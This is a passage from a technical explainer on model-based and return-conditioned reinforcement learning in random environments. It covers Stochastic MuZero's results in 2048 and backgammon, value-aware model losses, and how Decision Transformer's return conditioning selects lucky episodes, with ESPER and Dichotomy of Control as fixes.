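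Schrittwieser's post adds that Stochastic MuZero beat the best earlier 2048 programs, all of which were given the rules. Guei more cautiously calls Stochastic MuZero's score comparable to those of other learning programs. Guei's program reached a higher average of 625,377 and built a 32,768 tile in 72% of games. It uses the real rules and a search that averages over every possible new tile. The two programs also differ in almost every other respect, so the higher score doesn't show that chance nodes with learned outcomes are inferior.

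In backgammon, Stochastic MuZero beat GNU Backgammon, a strong free program, at its Grandmaster setting with a much smaller search, and it became stronger as it ran more simulations per move. At that setting, GNU Backgammon looks ahead three levels. With about 20 legal moves per position and 21 distinct dice rolls, three levels of moves with two rolls between them come to $20 \times 21 \times 20 \times 21 \times 20$, or about 3.5 million positions, which fits the "several million" in Schrittwieser's post. DeepMind's pseudocode uses 1,600 simulations per move for backgammon training, roughly one for every 2,200 positions that GNU Backgammon examines.

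In backgammon, the model learned a distribution with 21 outcomes, one for each distinct roll of two dice, without being given the rules. A correct model also has to assign them unequal probabilities, since a double such as 3–3 has probability 1/36 and a mixed roll such as 3–5 has probability 1/18.

| Game | Source of chance | Outcomes learned | Result for Stochastic MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | none | 1 | as strong as MuZero |
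| 2048 | new tile after each slide | several | far above MuZero, about 510,000 points on average |
| Backgammon | dice | 21 | stronger than GNU Backgammon's Grandmaster setting, with a far smaller search |

In backgammon, Stochastic MuZero models the opponent separately from the environment. The opponent's moves are ordinary decision nodes with the sign of the value reversed, and only the dice rolls are chance nodes. The search therefore treats the opponent as an adversary and the dice as random, whereas in the chess experiment a designer had to choose between the neutral and adversarial settings. The agent also learns from its own games, so the dice in its training data follow the same probabilities as the dice in later games.

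### Lower scores are not proof of optimism

These experiments measured how well the agents played. None reported the search's predicted value for the chosen move alongside the average result the agent then obtained, so none measured optimism directly. The scores show that a deterministic model lost a lot of performance in these games, and optimism is one possible reason.

A deterministic model in 2048 can undervalue moves as well as overvalue them. MuZero's search chooses its next slide without knowing where the new tile has landed. Like the open-loop planner that undervalued going up, it therefore undervalues positions where a good slide always exists but depends on the new tile. An agent that avoids such positions would score badly even though its value predictions were too low. The recorded slides that followed each move also reveal something about the tiles, which pushes the predictions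 up. Both errors affect the final score, so we can't tell from it how much each contributed.

The chess result points more towards overoptimistic planning, though the evidence is still indirect. The harm grew with the number of simulations, as one would expect if the search kept finding lines whose values were too high. A search that undervalued some good moves could also play worse than the two-player version, but it is harder to see why that harm would grow with more simulations.

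Measuring the gap would have taken little extra work, since the search already computes a value at the root for every move. In 2048, an experimenter could record that value, add up the discounted points that followed, and average the difference between the two over many games. In chess, a fair test would use opponents that play like the people in the training data. The networks learned their values from the results of human games, so they would mispredict results against Stockfish even if they modelled replies perfectly.

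### When fewer simulations train a stronger agent

Later work on 2048 turned up an odd result about search. Guei combined Stochastic MuZero with Gumbel MuZero, a variant designed to learn from very small searches. *Policy improvement by planning with Gumbel* (2022) describes how that variant picks the moves to examine at the root. It adds random noise $g$ to the policy network's score for each move and keeps the $n$ highest:

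$$\operatorname{argtop}\big(g + \text{logits},\; n\big)$$

The noise makes this equivalent to drawing $n$ different moves at random, with higher-probability moves more likely to be drawn. The search then uses its few simulations on those moves. Guei ran the combination with 2 to 50 simulations per move and reports that it greatly reduced the computation needed for training.

Surprisingly, agents trained on 2048 with only 3 simulations per move played better than agents trained with 16 or 50. In *An Empirical Analysis of Gumbel MuZero on Stochastic and Deterministic Einstein Würfelt Nicht!*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2024) investigated whether this was specific to 2048. They trained agents on EinStein würfelt nicht!, a board game in which a die decides which piece a player may move, and on four versions of it without randomness. The smaller search again produced stronger agents in the game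 with the die, but not in any of the four deterministic versions. Kuo and colleagues conclude that randomness gives the low-simulation agents their advantage.

These agents planned with a learned model that included chance nodes, so the finding is not another example of a deterministic model failing. Kuo and colleagues describe the 2048 method as a combination of Gumbel MuZero and Stochastic MuZero. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) also identifies it as Stochastic Gumbel MuZero, but uses a related method, Stochastic Gumbel AlphaZero, for its own study.

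The chess experiment changed only the search at playing time, after the networks were trained. The experiments in 2048 and EinStein würfelt nicht! changed the number of simulations during training, when the search both chooses the moves in practice games and produces the policy that the network learns to copy. A poor search during training can therefore do damage that a better search at playing time won't repair. After training, Stochastic MuZero played backgammon better with more simulations.

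One possible explanation is sampling noise. In Stochastic MuZero, the first visit to a move uses the afterstate's predicted value, which is already an average over outcomes. Later visits draw outcomes at random. In the coin bet with accurate networks, a search that visits each option once estimates them at 20, 15 and 15 and takes the sure payment. With three visits to each, the estimate for "call heads" is the average of 15 and two draws that are each 30 or 0. Both draws win one time in four, which makes the estimate $(15 + 30 + 30)/3 = 25$. The same can happen to "call tails", so at least one of the calls looks better than the sure payment 44% of the time. With 101 visits to each, that chance falls to about one in a thousand.

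So a search can do well with almost no draws or with very many, and do worst with a number in between. A real search visits promising moves more often, which would correct some of these mistakes, but 16 or 50 simulations give each move few draws in 2048. A slide that leaves eight empty cells has 16 possible outcomes. If a move gets 12 random draws, a 2 in any particular cell fails to appear 24% of the time, and a 4 in that cell fails to appear 86% of the time. Choosing the best of several such estimates favours moves whose draws left out the dangerous tile. Lucky draws again make the planner overoptimistic, even though its model is stochastic and could be exactly right.

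Nobody has shown that this is what happened. Errors in the learned model could also be the cause, since a deeper search relies more on predictions of predictions, and a stochastic game gives the model more to learn. Results on the deterministic versions of EinStein würfelt nicht! make it unlikely that deeper search with a learned model is harmful by itself, but the model could still be worse when there is a die. Another possible explanation is that weak searches produce more varied practice games.

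Training the same agents with the real rules in place of the learned model would separate these explanations. If 3 simulations still beat 50, errors in the model could not be the cause, leaving sampling or the way the agent learns from its search. If the advantage disappeared, the learned model would probably be the cause. DeepMind's developers set their agent to use 1,600 simulations per move in Leduc poker, a very small card game, because, according to a comment in the code, the number of possible chance outcomes is high. That is far above the range in which the 2048 agents got worse.

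## Why do deterministic models often work well in random environments?

MuZero fell far behind Stochastic MuZero in 2048, but the same deterministic design has lost very little in some other random environments.

### Atari with sticky actions

The standard Atari emulator is deterministic, so an agent could in principle do well by memorising a sequence of button presses. To prevent this, researchers add sticky actions, which give the emulator a 25% chance at each time step of ignoring the chosen action and repeating the previous one. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero on Ms. Pacman with and without sticky actions, in five runs each, to check that it wasn't exploiting the determinism. DeepMind researchers later ran MuZero with sticky actions on all 57 games and compared it with the original agent, using 200 million frames for each. They normalised scores so that 0% is random play and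 100% is a human player's performance.

| | Without sticky actions | With sticky actions |
|---|---|---|
| Median over 57 games | 741.7% | 692.9% |
| Mean over 57 games | 2,183.6% | 2,188.4% |
| Points in Ms. Pacman | 59,422 | 51,310 |

The researchers concluded that sticky actions did not affect performance, but scores in some games changed greatly in ways that are not visible in the averages. Chopper Command fell from 14,614% to 124% while Time Pilot rose from 10,818% to 25,504%, and the two changes nearly cancel in the mean. Many of these changes are probably noise between training runs. When Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero ten times on Q*bert with the same settings, its average score was 237,394 with a standard deviation of 193,266. But Amidar, which fell from 759% to 88%, and Chopper Command both stayed low when the researchers repeated the sticky-action test with an improved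 network, even though that network raised the median to 1,006.4%. Sticky actions may therefore have lowered scores in a few games.

Sticky actions are also a mild form of randomness. If a button press fails to register, the character usually moves slightly late, and the agent sees this on the next screen and corrects it. If a move is worth 100 points when it registers and 99 when it doesn't, a model that predicts either outcome is wrong by at most one point, which rarely changes the choice of action. In 2048, by contrast, one badly placed tile can end the game. Good results with sticky actions show that a deterministic model can work well when the possible outcomes have similar values, but they are little evidence of how it performs when the values differ widely.

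### One latent state can carry the right average

A deterministic model can also be exactly right about outcomes with very different values. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, proved that under certain conditions there is a deterministic function $f^*$ that satisfies

$$V\big(f^*(\phi(x))\big) = \mathbb{E}\big[V(\phi(x')) \mid x\big]$$

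Here $\phi$ is the encoder, $x$ the current state, $x'$ the random next state and $V$ the value function. The function $f^*$ returns one latent state whose value equals the average value of all the real next states. The proof leaves out the action to keep the notation short, but the result holds for each action separately.

In the pedestrian example, passing on the left is worth −45 on average. If the value rises smoothly from −100 for a collision to 10 for a safe pass, some near miss in between is worth exactly −45. A model that predicts this near miss predicts an outcome that never happens, but its value matches the average, so the planner correctly brakes.

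The general proof follows the same steps. The average value lies between the lowest and highest values of $V$. If $V$ is continuous and the states form one connected space, $V$ takes every value in between, so at least one state has the average value, and $f^*$ returns that state's encoding. The theorem also requires the state space to be compact (roughly, bounded and including its edges), the probabilities of the next states to change continuously with the current state, and the encoder to be continuous and give every state a different encoding.

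Board positions do not form a connected space, so the theorem does not directly cover backgammon or 2048. But a neural network's value function is usually continuous over all latent vectors, including those that encode no board. On a straight line between the encodings of a won position and a lost one, the function takes every value in between, so some vector on the line has the average value of the possible outcomes.

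Training on squared error in value can find such a function, because that error is smallest when the predicted value equals the average. Voelcker and colleagues proved only that $f^*$ exists, and they stress that learning it may still be very hard. The right $f^*$ also depends on $V$, which keeps changing while the agent learns.

Many newer agents, including TD-MPC2, also train the predicted latent state to match the encoding of the real next state. This helps early in training, before the value function is accurate. But in a random environment, it pulls the prediction towards the average encoding of the possible next states. Unless $V$ is linear, the value of that average encoding generally differs from the average value of those states, so this loss can conflict with the value loss.

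### Why the second step is harder

Suppose an agent can take a guaranteed reward of 25 or enter a room. In the room, a coin toss turns on either a red or a blue lamp, and the agent sees the lamp before pulling one of two levers. If the lamp is red, lever A gives 30 and lever B gives nothing. If it is blue, lever A gives nothing and lever B gives 10. An agent that pulls the better lever for each lamp gets 20 on average in the room, so it should take the guaranteed 25.

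A deterministic model can represent "enter the room" by one latent state with a value of 20, and a planner that looks one step ahead will choose correctly. A planner that looks two steps ahead also needs the model to predict what each lever pays from that single state. The answer depends on who pulled the levers in the training data:

| How the planner values entering the room | Predicted payoff of A | Predicted payoff of B | Value of entering |
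|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | not needed | not needed | 20 |
| Two steps ahead, data from random lever pulls | 15 | 5 | 15 |
| Two steps ahead, data from an agent that always chose the better lever | 30 | 10 | 30 |

With random data, the planner undervalues the room because it has to commit to a lever before the lamp comes on. With skilled data, it overvalues the room, as in the bear example, because the recorded agent pulled lever A only under the red lamp. The two-step value would be correct only if the recorded agent happened to choose the better lever exactly two thirds of the time. To represent the agent's real options, the tree needs a separate node for each lamp.

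A deterministic model can also go wrong after the first step, because it makes its next prediction from a latent state that only has to have the right value. A near miss may have the same value as an even chance of a collision or an open road, but what happens next is different. Voelcker, Ahmadian and colleagues (2023) found in *λ-models* that training a model to get only the next step's value right did not give good performance, so they trained it on predictions at every step up to a fixed horizon. This forces the network to compromise between accuracy at one step and at several.

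### A stochastic model with the wrong loss

Replacing the deterministic model with one that samples its predictions seems an obvious improvement. But the 2025 paper shows that it can make things worse if the developer keeps the usual loss. Suppose the model draws a latent state $\hat z$ at random, and the loss compares its value with the value of the state $z'$ that really followed. Since the two draws are independent,

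$$\mathbb{E}\big[(V(\hat z) - V(z'))^2\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}[V(\hat z)] - \mathbb{E}[V(z')]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}[V(\hat z)] + \mathrm{Var}[V(z')]$$

The first term on the right is the error that training should reduce, and the last term doesn't depend on the model. The middle term, which is zero for a deterministic model, penalises a stochastic model for spreading its predictions, even when the real outcomes are equally spread. Voelcker and colleagues call such a loss uncalibrated, because the model with the lowest loss may not have the right average value.

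A gamble that pays +10 with probability 0.9 and −100 with probability 0.1 has an average value of −1. A model with exactly these probabilities has no squared error in its average, but its variance is 1,089. A model that always predicts +10 has a squared error of $11^2 = 121$ and no variance. Training would produce the second model, and the planner would value the gamble at +10. This assumes that the model can predict only those two outcomes. If it could also predict a state worth exactly −1, it would achieve the lowest loss by always predicting that state. It would then have the right average value but would not represent the randomness.

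Averaging $k$ samples from the model before comparing divides the extra variance by $k$. Voelcker and colleagues remove the rest by estimating the variance from the same samples and subtracting it:

$$\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} V(\hat z_i) - V(z')\Big)^2 - \frac{1}{k}\,\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}\big[V(\hat z)\big]$$

This needs at least two samples per prediction. A related bias in reinforcement learning is hard to correct because the correction requires several independent outcomes from the same real state. Here the extra samples come from the model, so generating them takes only computation.

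MuZero's loss has another problem with stochastic models, because it trains the value function together with the model. Suppose a perfect model of the lamp room draws "red" when the lamp in the recorded episode was blue. The loss then trains the value of the red state towards the 10 that the agent earned under the blue lamp. The red state's true value is 30, but half of its training targets are 30 and half are 10, so the network learns 20. The blue state's true value is 10, and the network learns 20 for it too. The average over both lamps is right, but the planner can no longer distinguish the two states by value.

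Subtracting the variance does not fix this, because it guarantees only the right average. Voelcker and colleagues therefore recommend training the model with the corrected loss and learning the value function separately, with an ordinary method that compares each state with the reward and state that followed it.

Stochastic MuZero is listed among the methods that kept the usual loss. During training, however, its dynamics function receives the code of the outcome that occurred, so the predicted state and the training target belong to the same outcome. The argument about independent draws therefore should not apply to it directly.

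### Tests of the losses

In the 2023 paper, Voelcker and colleagues tested these ideas on 16 small, randomly generated problems with 50 states each. A parameter set the probability that a state led to its main successor, and nine other successors shared the rest. The policy was fixed, so the only task was to estimate values. They compared MuZero's loss with IterVAML, which trains only the model on value errors and learns the value function separately, and with maximum likelihood, which fits the probabilities of the next states without regard to value. When the models were large enough to represent the true probabilities, the average errors were:

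| Training method | Main successor has probability 0.75 | Deterministic problem |
|---|---|---|
| IterVAML | 0.0027 | 0.0023 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.0026 | 0.0044 |
| MuZero's loss | 2.5132 | 0.0048 |

All three methods learned stochastic models, so this is a fair test of the bias in MuZero's loss, and the bias is large. Replacing only the way MuZero learns values made its results almost identical to IterVAML's, so the difference came from the value learning.

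They also tested a deterministic latent model on humanoid-run, in which a simulated human body learns to run. They added random noise to each action after recording it, so the noise was part of the environment. With weak noise, every method kept its performance. With strong noise, the performance of the agent trained with MuZero's loss dropped to the level of a baseline that learned only to predict latent states, while the IterVAML agent's performance dropped less.

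The paper attributes this to the bias in MuZero's value learning, but that explanation is doubtful. The paper's proof assumes a stochastic model, while the networks in this experiment were deterministic. According to the 2025 analysis, MuZero's loss is unbiased for a deterministic model even in a random environment. The agents also used different value targets, with MuZero's based on real rewards and IterVAML's on the model's predictions. Both also used the loss that pulls latent states towards their average. The experiment shows that one deterministic agent handled noise worse than another, but it doesn't identify the cause.

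The 2025 paper tested the corrected loss on 1,000 random problems of the same size, with models too small to represent every transition exactly. The correction made no difference in nearly deterministic problems, but it reliably gave the lowest value error in the others. The uncorrected MuZero loss did badly even in deterministic problems, because its bias depends on the randomness of the model, not of the environment, and the models started training with widely spread predictions.

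For a harder test, Voelcker and colleagues used seven control tasks in which a simulated humanoid or dog learns to move. Correcting the MuZero loss clearly improved stochastic models on the humanoid tasks but made less difference on the dog tasks. Stochastic models beat deterministic ones on the dog tasks, but a deterministic model trained with the IterVAML loss did best on the humanoid tasks. The simulators are deterministic, so the advantage on the dog tasks can't come from modelling chance. They suggest that a stochastic model makes it harder for the agent to exploit errors in the model. Because all seven tasks are deterministic, the results don't show whether a stochastic model plans better in a random environment.

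### What protects MuZero's search

Rezende and colleagues were surprised at how well MuZero did in stochastic environments, given that its model is confounded from the second action onwards. They inspected its search trees in the bear problem and found four features that reduce the harm from this confounding.

The first is the correct value after the first action. When the search first tries "enter the room", it gets 20, the correct average, rather than the inflated 30 for lever A. Because 20 is less than the guaranteed 25, the search is unlikely to return and look deeper.

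The second is the policy prior, the learned policy's probability for each action, which sets the size of the exploration bonus. If the agent has usually taken the sure 25 in the past, the bonus for entering the room is small and the search rarely goes there. But if the action that leads to the overrated branch is already the most probable one, the prior steers the search toward it.

The third reason is averaging. MuZero's estimate for an action is the average over all visits, so the correct first value has a weight of $1/n$ after $n$ visits. With a first value of 20 and 30 on every later visit, the average reaches 25 at the second visit and about 26.7 at the third, enough to beat the sure payment. The protection is weak against a branch that looks much better than it is, and it fades as the number of simulations grows. In Atari, MuZero ran only 50 simulations per move, so the protection could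 not fade much.

The fourth feature applies when the developer adds chance nodes to the tree. Chance nodes make the tree wider, so with the same number of simulations the search goes less deep and relies more on the correct first values. Rezende and colleagues saw this help even a model that ignored the outcomes at the chance nodes, although they don't recommend combining such a model with chance nodes.

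Much of MuZero's performance may not depend on deep search. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested variants of MuZero on eight tasks, including Go and a version of Pacman with randomly moving ghosts. On a scale where a randomly initialised policy scores 0% and the full agent scores 100%, a variant that looked only one step ahead and didn't use the tree search to act reached a median of 46.7%. Adding the full search only to compute what the policy should learn raised the median to 68.5%, while adding it only to choose actions during training gave 66.7%. Planning helped most while the agent was learning, and in many tasks a shallow search was enough. Two-step planning did surprisingly well even in Go. If an agent gains little from predictions several steps ahead, errors in those predictions do it little harm.

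### How far to trust the model away from familiar actions

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured how accurately MuZero's model predicts the rewards from a given sequence of actions. They trained 30 agents on the pole-balancing task Cart Pole, 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. All three environments were deterministic, so any error came from the model and not from chance.

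The predictions for the agent's own behaviour were almost perfect one step ahead and got worse with each further step. The researchers listed every sequence of 4 actions (8 in Cart Pole) and ranked them by how likely the agent was to choose them. The error was larger for less likely sequences. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were also poor at evaluating the better policies that the same agent learned later. That limits planning, because a search can't find a better policy if the model doesn't predict that it is better.

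To see how this affects decisions, He and colleagues removed the value network from the search and estimated values by playing random actions inside the model. They compared searches with and without the policy prior. Without the prior, planning with the learned model worked to some extent in Cart Pole and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the prior, planning did better than the policy network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though by much less than planning with the true rules, and it did no better in Breakout. In Cart Pole, the search with the prior also visited sequences for which the model's errors were smaller. He and colleagues suggest that the prior both saves computation and keeps the search where the model is accurate.

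The same feature should limit overoptimism caused by chance. If the agent almost always takes the same action regardless of the preceding outcome, the action reveals almost nothing about that outcome, so there is little confounding. In the lamp room, overoptimism arises because the agent chooses each lever only half of the time, and the choice reveals the lamp. A prior that favours nearly certain actions steers the search towards predictions with little confounding, but also makes it harder for the agent to discover anything better than its current habits.

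### Conditions a practitioner can check

If a developer can reset the environment to a chosen state, the simplest test of a deterministic model is to repeat one action 100 times from that state and evaluate each resulting state. If the values differ by much less than the gap in value between the best two actions, as with most sticky actions, the choice of action hardly depends on which outcome the model predicts. If they differ a lot, the developer can compare their average with the value of the model's single predicted state. A match means the model is right about that one step, whatever the predicted state looks like.

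The developer can then run the agent's policy on the same 100 states. If it chooses the same action in nearly all of them, one node in the tree can represent all the outcomes with little loss. If its choices are split, as between the two levers, predictions beyond the first action may be unreliable, and the developer can limit the search to one step or give the tree separate branches.

A developer can also freeze the networks and increase the number of simulations, as in the chess experiment with the hidden opponent, while recording both the search's predicted value and the return that follows. If the prediction rises and the return doesn't, the search is finding lines that the model overrates. Model error can cause the same pattern in deterministic environments, so this result alone doesn't show that chance is responsible, and the reset test is still needed. Recording how probable the chosen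 sequences were under the policy that produced the training data also helps, since He and colleagues found the largest errors among the least probable sequences.

A developer who switches to a model that samples its predictions should also check the loss. One quick test is to train the model on a small problem with known probabilities and see whether the spread of its predicted values is smaller than the true spread.

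## Why does asking a sequence model for a high return select lucky episodes?

MuZero chooses an action by comparing predicted values. A return-conditioned model instead learns from recorded episodes which action usually came before each return, and the user then asks for a high return. In a random environment, some episodes have high returns because of luck, so this request selects those episodes along with the skilful ones, even though no planner searches for a favourable outcome.

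### How Decision Transformer works

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) introduced the best-known model of this kind in *Decision Transformer*. It is a method for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try anything out. For each step of each recorded episode, a program adds up the rewards from that step to the end. This sum is the return-to-go. If an episode paid 2, 0 and 5, its returns-to-go are 7, 5 and 5. The transformer reads the last few steps, each as a return-to-go, a state and an action, and learns to predict the action that the recorded agent took next. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the loss as

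$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\sum_{t} \ell\big(f_\theta(\hat R_{\le t},\, s_{\le t},\, a_{<t}),\; a_t\big)\Big]$$

where $\tau$ is a recorded episode, $\hat R$ the return-to-go and $f_\theta$ the network. The error $\ell$ is cross-entropy when the agent picks from a list of actions and squared error when actions are continuous, such as steering angles. Squared error again leads to an average, in this case of the recorded actions.

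Future rewards are unknown when the agent acts, so the user sets the first return-to-go as a target. The program then subtracts each reward as it arrives. According to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), users generally set the target above the highest theoretically possible return to encourage good behaviour, although targets that are much too high or too low worsen performance.

Decision Transformer never estimates a value. The textbook describes it as closer to imitation, because it copies the actions of episodes that had the desired return. This makes training simple and stable, and Chen, Lu and their co-authors reported that it matched or beat leading offline methods on Atari games, simulated robots and a memory task. These results are only weak evidence of how well it handles chance. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) point out in *You Can't Count on Luck* that most offline learning benchmarks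 are deterministic or nearly so, which hides the weakness they describe.

### What the request does to the probabilities

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, training recovers how often the recorded agent took each action in episodes that had a given return. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, rewrite that frequency with Bayes' rule. Let $\beta$ be the behaviour policy and $g$ the requested return:

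$$\pi(a \mid s, g) \;=\; \beta(a \mid s)\;\frac{P_\beta(g \mid s, a)}{P_\beta(g \mid s)}$$

The denominator is the same for every action, so the model favours an action based on how often the recorded agent took it and how often it led to a return of exactly $g$. The action's average return doesn't appear in the formula. When returns vary continuously, the same formula holds with probability densities, as *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out.

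In the earlier example of two gambles, action 1 returns +10 or −10 and action 2 returns 6 or 4, each with equal odds. Suppose the recordings contain both actions equally often. Only action 1 ever led to a return of 10, so a model asked for 10 always takes action 1 and gets 0 on average. The planner that assumed the best outcome made the same choice and overestimated its average return by the same 10. A model asked for 6 always takes action 2 and gets 5 on average. The user can therefore get the right action by asking for the right return, but a user who already knew which return to ask for would have little need for the model.

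### A gamble that more data cannot fix

Paster and colleagues constructed a case in which asking for a return of 1 looks reasonable. An agent has three actions, and the recorded agent took each a third of the time. The first always pays 1. The second pays 1 half of the time and loses an average of 6 the other half, so it averages −2.5. The third is a gamble that never pays exactly 1 and has the lowest average payoff.

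The best average return is 1, so the user asks for 1. In 600 recorded episodes, about 200 took the sure payment and all of them returned 1. Another 200 took the first gamble, and about 100 of them returned 1. One third of the 300 episodes with the requested return were therefore gambles, and the model gambles a third of the time. Its average return is

$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times (-2.5) \approx -0.17$$

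although a sure 1 is available. The model does collect the requested 1 in five episodes out of six, and in the sixth it loses about 6.

With 60,000 episodes the counts would be 20,000 and 10,000, and the model would still gamble a third of the time. The mix of behaviour in the recordings matters more than the number of episodes. If the recorded agent had taken the first gamble nine times as often as the sure payment, the model would gamble 82% of the time and average −1.86.

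### Which targets can a policy reliably reach?

The gamble wins in all 300 episodes that returned 1. No policy could make it win every time in the real environment, so it makes no sense to treat these episodes as demonstrations of how to get a return of 1.

Paster and colleagues turn this observation into a theorem. Let $I(\tau)$ be any label that a program can compute from a finished episode $\tau$, such as its return or its last state. A target $z$ is consistently achievable if a policy trained on these labels and asked for $z$ always produces episodes with the label $z$. The theorem applies to any target that occurs in the data, and it assumes a perfectly trained policy that remembers the whole episode so far. The target is then consistently achievable if and only if

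$$p(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}) \;=\; p(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1},\, I(\tau) = z)$$

at every step, with both probabilities taken from the recorded data. In words, someone who knows what has happened so far must learn nothing about the environment's next move from being told that the episode will reach the target. A return of 1 fails this test, because the gamble wins half of the time in general and every time in episodes that returned 1. The label "took the sure payment" passes.

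The proof uses the fact that a policy can copy the agent's actions in an episode but not the environment's responses. A policy trained on the episodes that reached the target reproduces their action probabilities, but the environment still responds with its usual probabilities. If the environment's responses had those same probabilities in the selected episodes, the policy generates the same kind of episodes, and they all reach the target. Otherwise, some of its episodes will differ from the ones it learned from.

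An earlier version of the theorem wrongly allowed policies that see only the current state. Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) gave a counterexample in *Dichotomy of Control* that uses a deterministic environment. An agent makes two choices in a row, each 0 or 1, and the label records whether they match. Among the matching episodes, each choice is 0 half of the time. A policy with no memory of its first choice therefore picks the second at random and fails to match half of the time. Paster and colleagues accepted the correction, so the theorem now requires memory. They add that policies without memory still work well in practice with their method.

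### ESPER replaces the return with an average

The theorem suggests using labels that carry no information about chance events, because the agent can then expect to earn the average return of all episodes with a given label. Paster and colleagues propose ESPER, which learns such labels in three phases.

The first phase sorts the episodes into clusters. One network reads a whole episode and assigns it a discrete label. A second network uses the label to predict the agent's actions, and a third uses it to predict the environment's next state. The labelling network minimises

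$$\mathbb{E}\Big[-\beta_{\text{act}} \log p_\theta(a_t \mid s_t, I(\tau)) \;+\; \beta_{\text{adv}} \log p_\phi(s_{t+1} \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, s_t, a_t, I(\tau))\Big]$$

The first term rewards labels that help to predict actions. The second penalises labels that help to predict the next state, while the network $p_\phi$ is trained to predict that state from them as accurately as possible. This adversarial training removes information about chance from the labels. Without the first term, the labelling network could minimise the penalty by giving every episode the same label.

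In the second phase, another network learns the average return of each cluster by minimising squared error. In the third, ESPER trains a Decision Transformer with these averages in place of the recorded returns. In the gambling example, the clusters should correspond to the three actions. Only the sure payment is then labelled 1, so a model asked for a return of 1 always takes it.

Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on three stochastic tasks. The first was the gambling example, with 100,000 steps of random play. The second was Connect Four against an opponent that plays perfectly except for a 20% chance of failing to place a disc in the rightmost column when it should. Half of the recorded games came from a near-perfect player, which wins reliably, and half from a player that only used the rightmost column, which wins only if the opponent fails to block it. The third was a version of 2048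 that ends with a reward of 1 when the player builds a 128 tile, with recordings from a trained agent and a random one.

The comparison also includes conservative Q-learning, which learns a value for each action and keeps its estimates low where there is little supporting data. The table gives each method's best average return over three training runs, out of a maximum of 1.

| Task | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
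|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Decision Transformer's average return of −0.02 in the gambling task is consistent with the calculated −0.17, because an average over 100 evaluation episodes of that policy has a standard error of about 0.26. The table also reports each method's result at its best target, which tends to raise the reported score.

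The Connect Four result is less clear. According to the paper's text, return conditioning scored at most 0.2 there, which fits the 0.24 it reports for a simple feed-forward network but not the 0.80 it reports for a transformer. ESPER scored 0.99 with either network, so the size of its lead depended heavily on the network used for return conditioning. The paper doesn't explain why.

Two further tests support the luck explanation. Increasing the 2048 data from 5% to all 5 million steps did not improve return conditioning, but it brought ESPER's results closer to the requested returns. In the gambling task, Paster and colleagues trained ESPER with many settings and found that agents did worse when their labels helped predict the environment's next state, as the theorem implies.

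ESPER should gain nothing in a deterministic environment, where there is no luck to remove. The next state is predictable without any label, so only the action term of the clustering loss remains active, and the best clustering gives each episode its own cluster and its original return. On nine datasets of simulated robots, ESPER averages 64.2, Decision Transformer 62.7 and conservative Q-learning 63.8. Benchmarks of this kind can't distinguish a method that handles luck from one that ignores it.

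ESPER's developers acknowledge three weaknesses. It needs a reasonably good model of the environment, and its adversarial training is sensitive to settings. The same recordings can also be clustered in many ways, so results can vary from run to run.

### Dichotomy of Control

Yang and colleagues begin with a more extreme gamble. One action gives a reward of 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing, and the other always gives 10. A model asked for a return of 100, the best in the data, always takes the gamble and averages 1. If the data contained both actions equally often, the recorded agent averaged 5.5, so the model does worse than the behaviour it learned from.

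Their method also learns a label $z$ for each episode, in this case a vector drawn from a learned distribution $q(z \mid \tau)$. The policy trains to imitate the recorded actions given $z$, under two constraints at every step:

$$\mathrm{MI}(r_t;\, z \mid \tau_{0:t-1}, s_t, a_t) = 0 \qquad\qquad \mathrm{MI}(s_{t+1};\, z \mid \tau_{0:t-1}, s_t, a_t) = 0$$

MI is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and $\tau_{0:t-1}$ is the episode so far. The constraints allow $z$ to describe what the agent will do but not how the environment will respond.

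In the bear example, if $z$ recorded that the agent hugged the bear, it would reveal that the bear was probably a teddy, which the second constraint forbids. A label that records only whether the agent went to the forest is allowed. The average return for the forest label is 0.425, which is what the old behaviour earned there, so the agent correctly stays at home, where the return is 0.6.

ESPER's second term serves the same purpose as Dichotomy of Control's constraint on the next state, but Yang and colleagues identify two differences. ESPER's penalty covers only the next state, so it can miss randomness in the reward. ESPER also gives the policy an average return instead of the label, which merges clusters with the same average. If driving north around a lake and driving south around it have the same average return, the policy may mix the two. Dichotomy of Control gives the policy the label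 $z$ itself. A separate network $V(z)$ learns the average return for each label, and when the agent has to act, many labels are sampled and the policy receives the one with the highest $V(z)$.

Yang and colleagues proved that $V(z)$ then equals the average return the policy earns, so the method does not overestimate returns. The proof assumes that the constraints hold exactly, that the networks have learned perfectly, and that the environment behaves as it did in the recordings. In practice, training only penalizes violations of the constraints, and picking the label with the largest $V(z)$ can still select one whose value is overestimated because of ordinary model error.

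Their baseline was a common alternative that penalises all information about the future in $z$, including the agent's own actions. A strong penalty stops the label from describing different behaviours, while a weak one leaves information about luck in the label.

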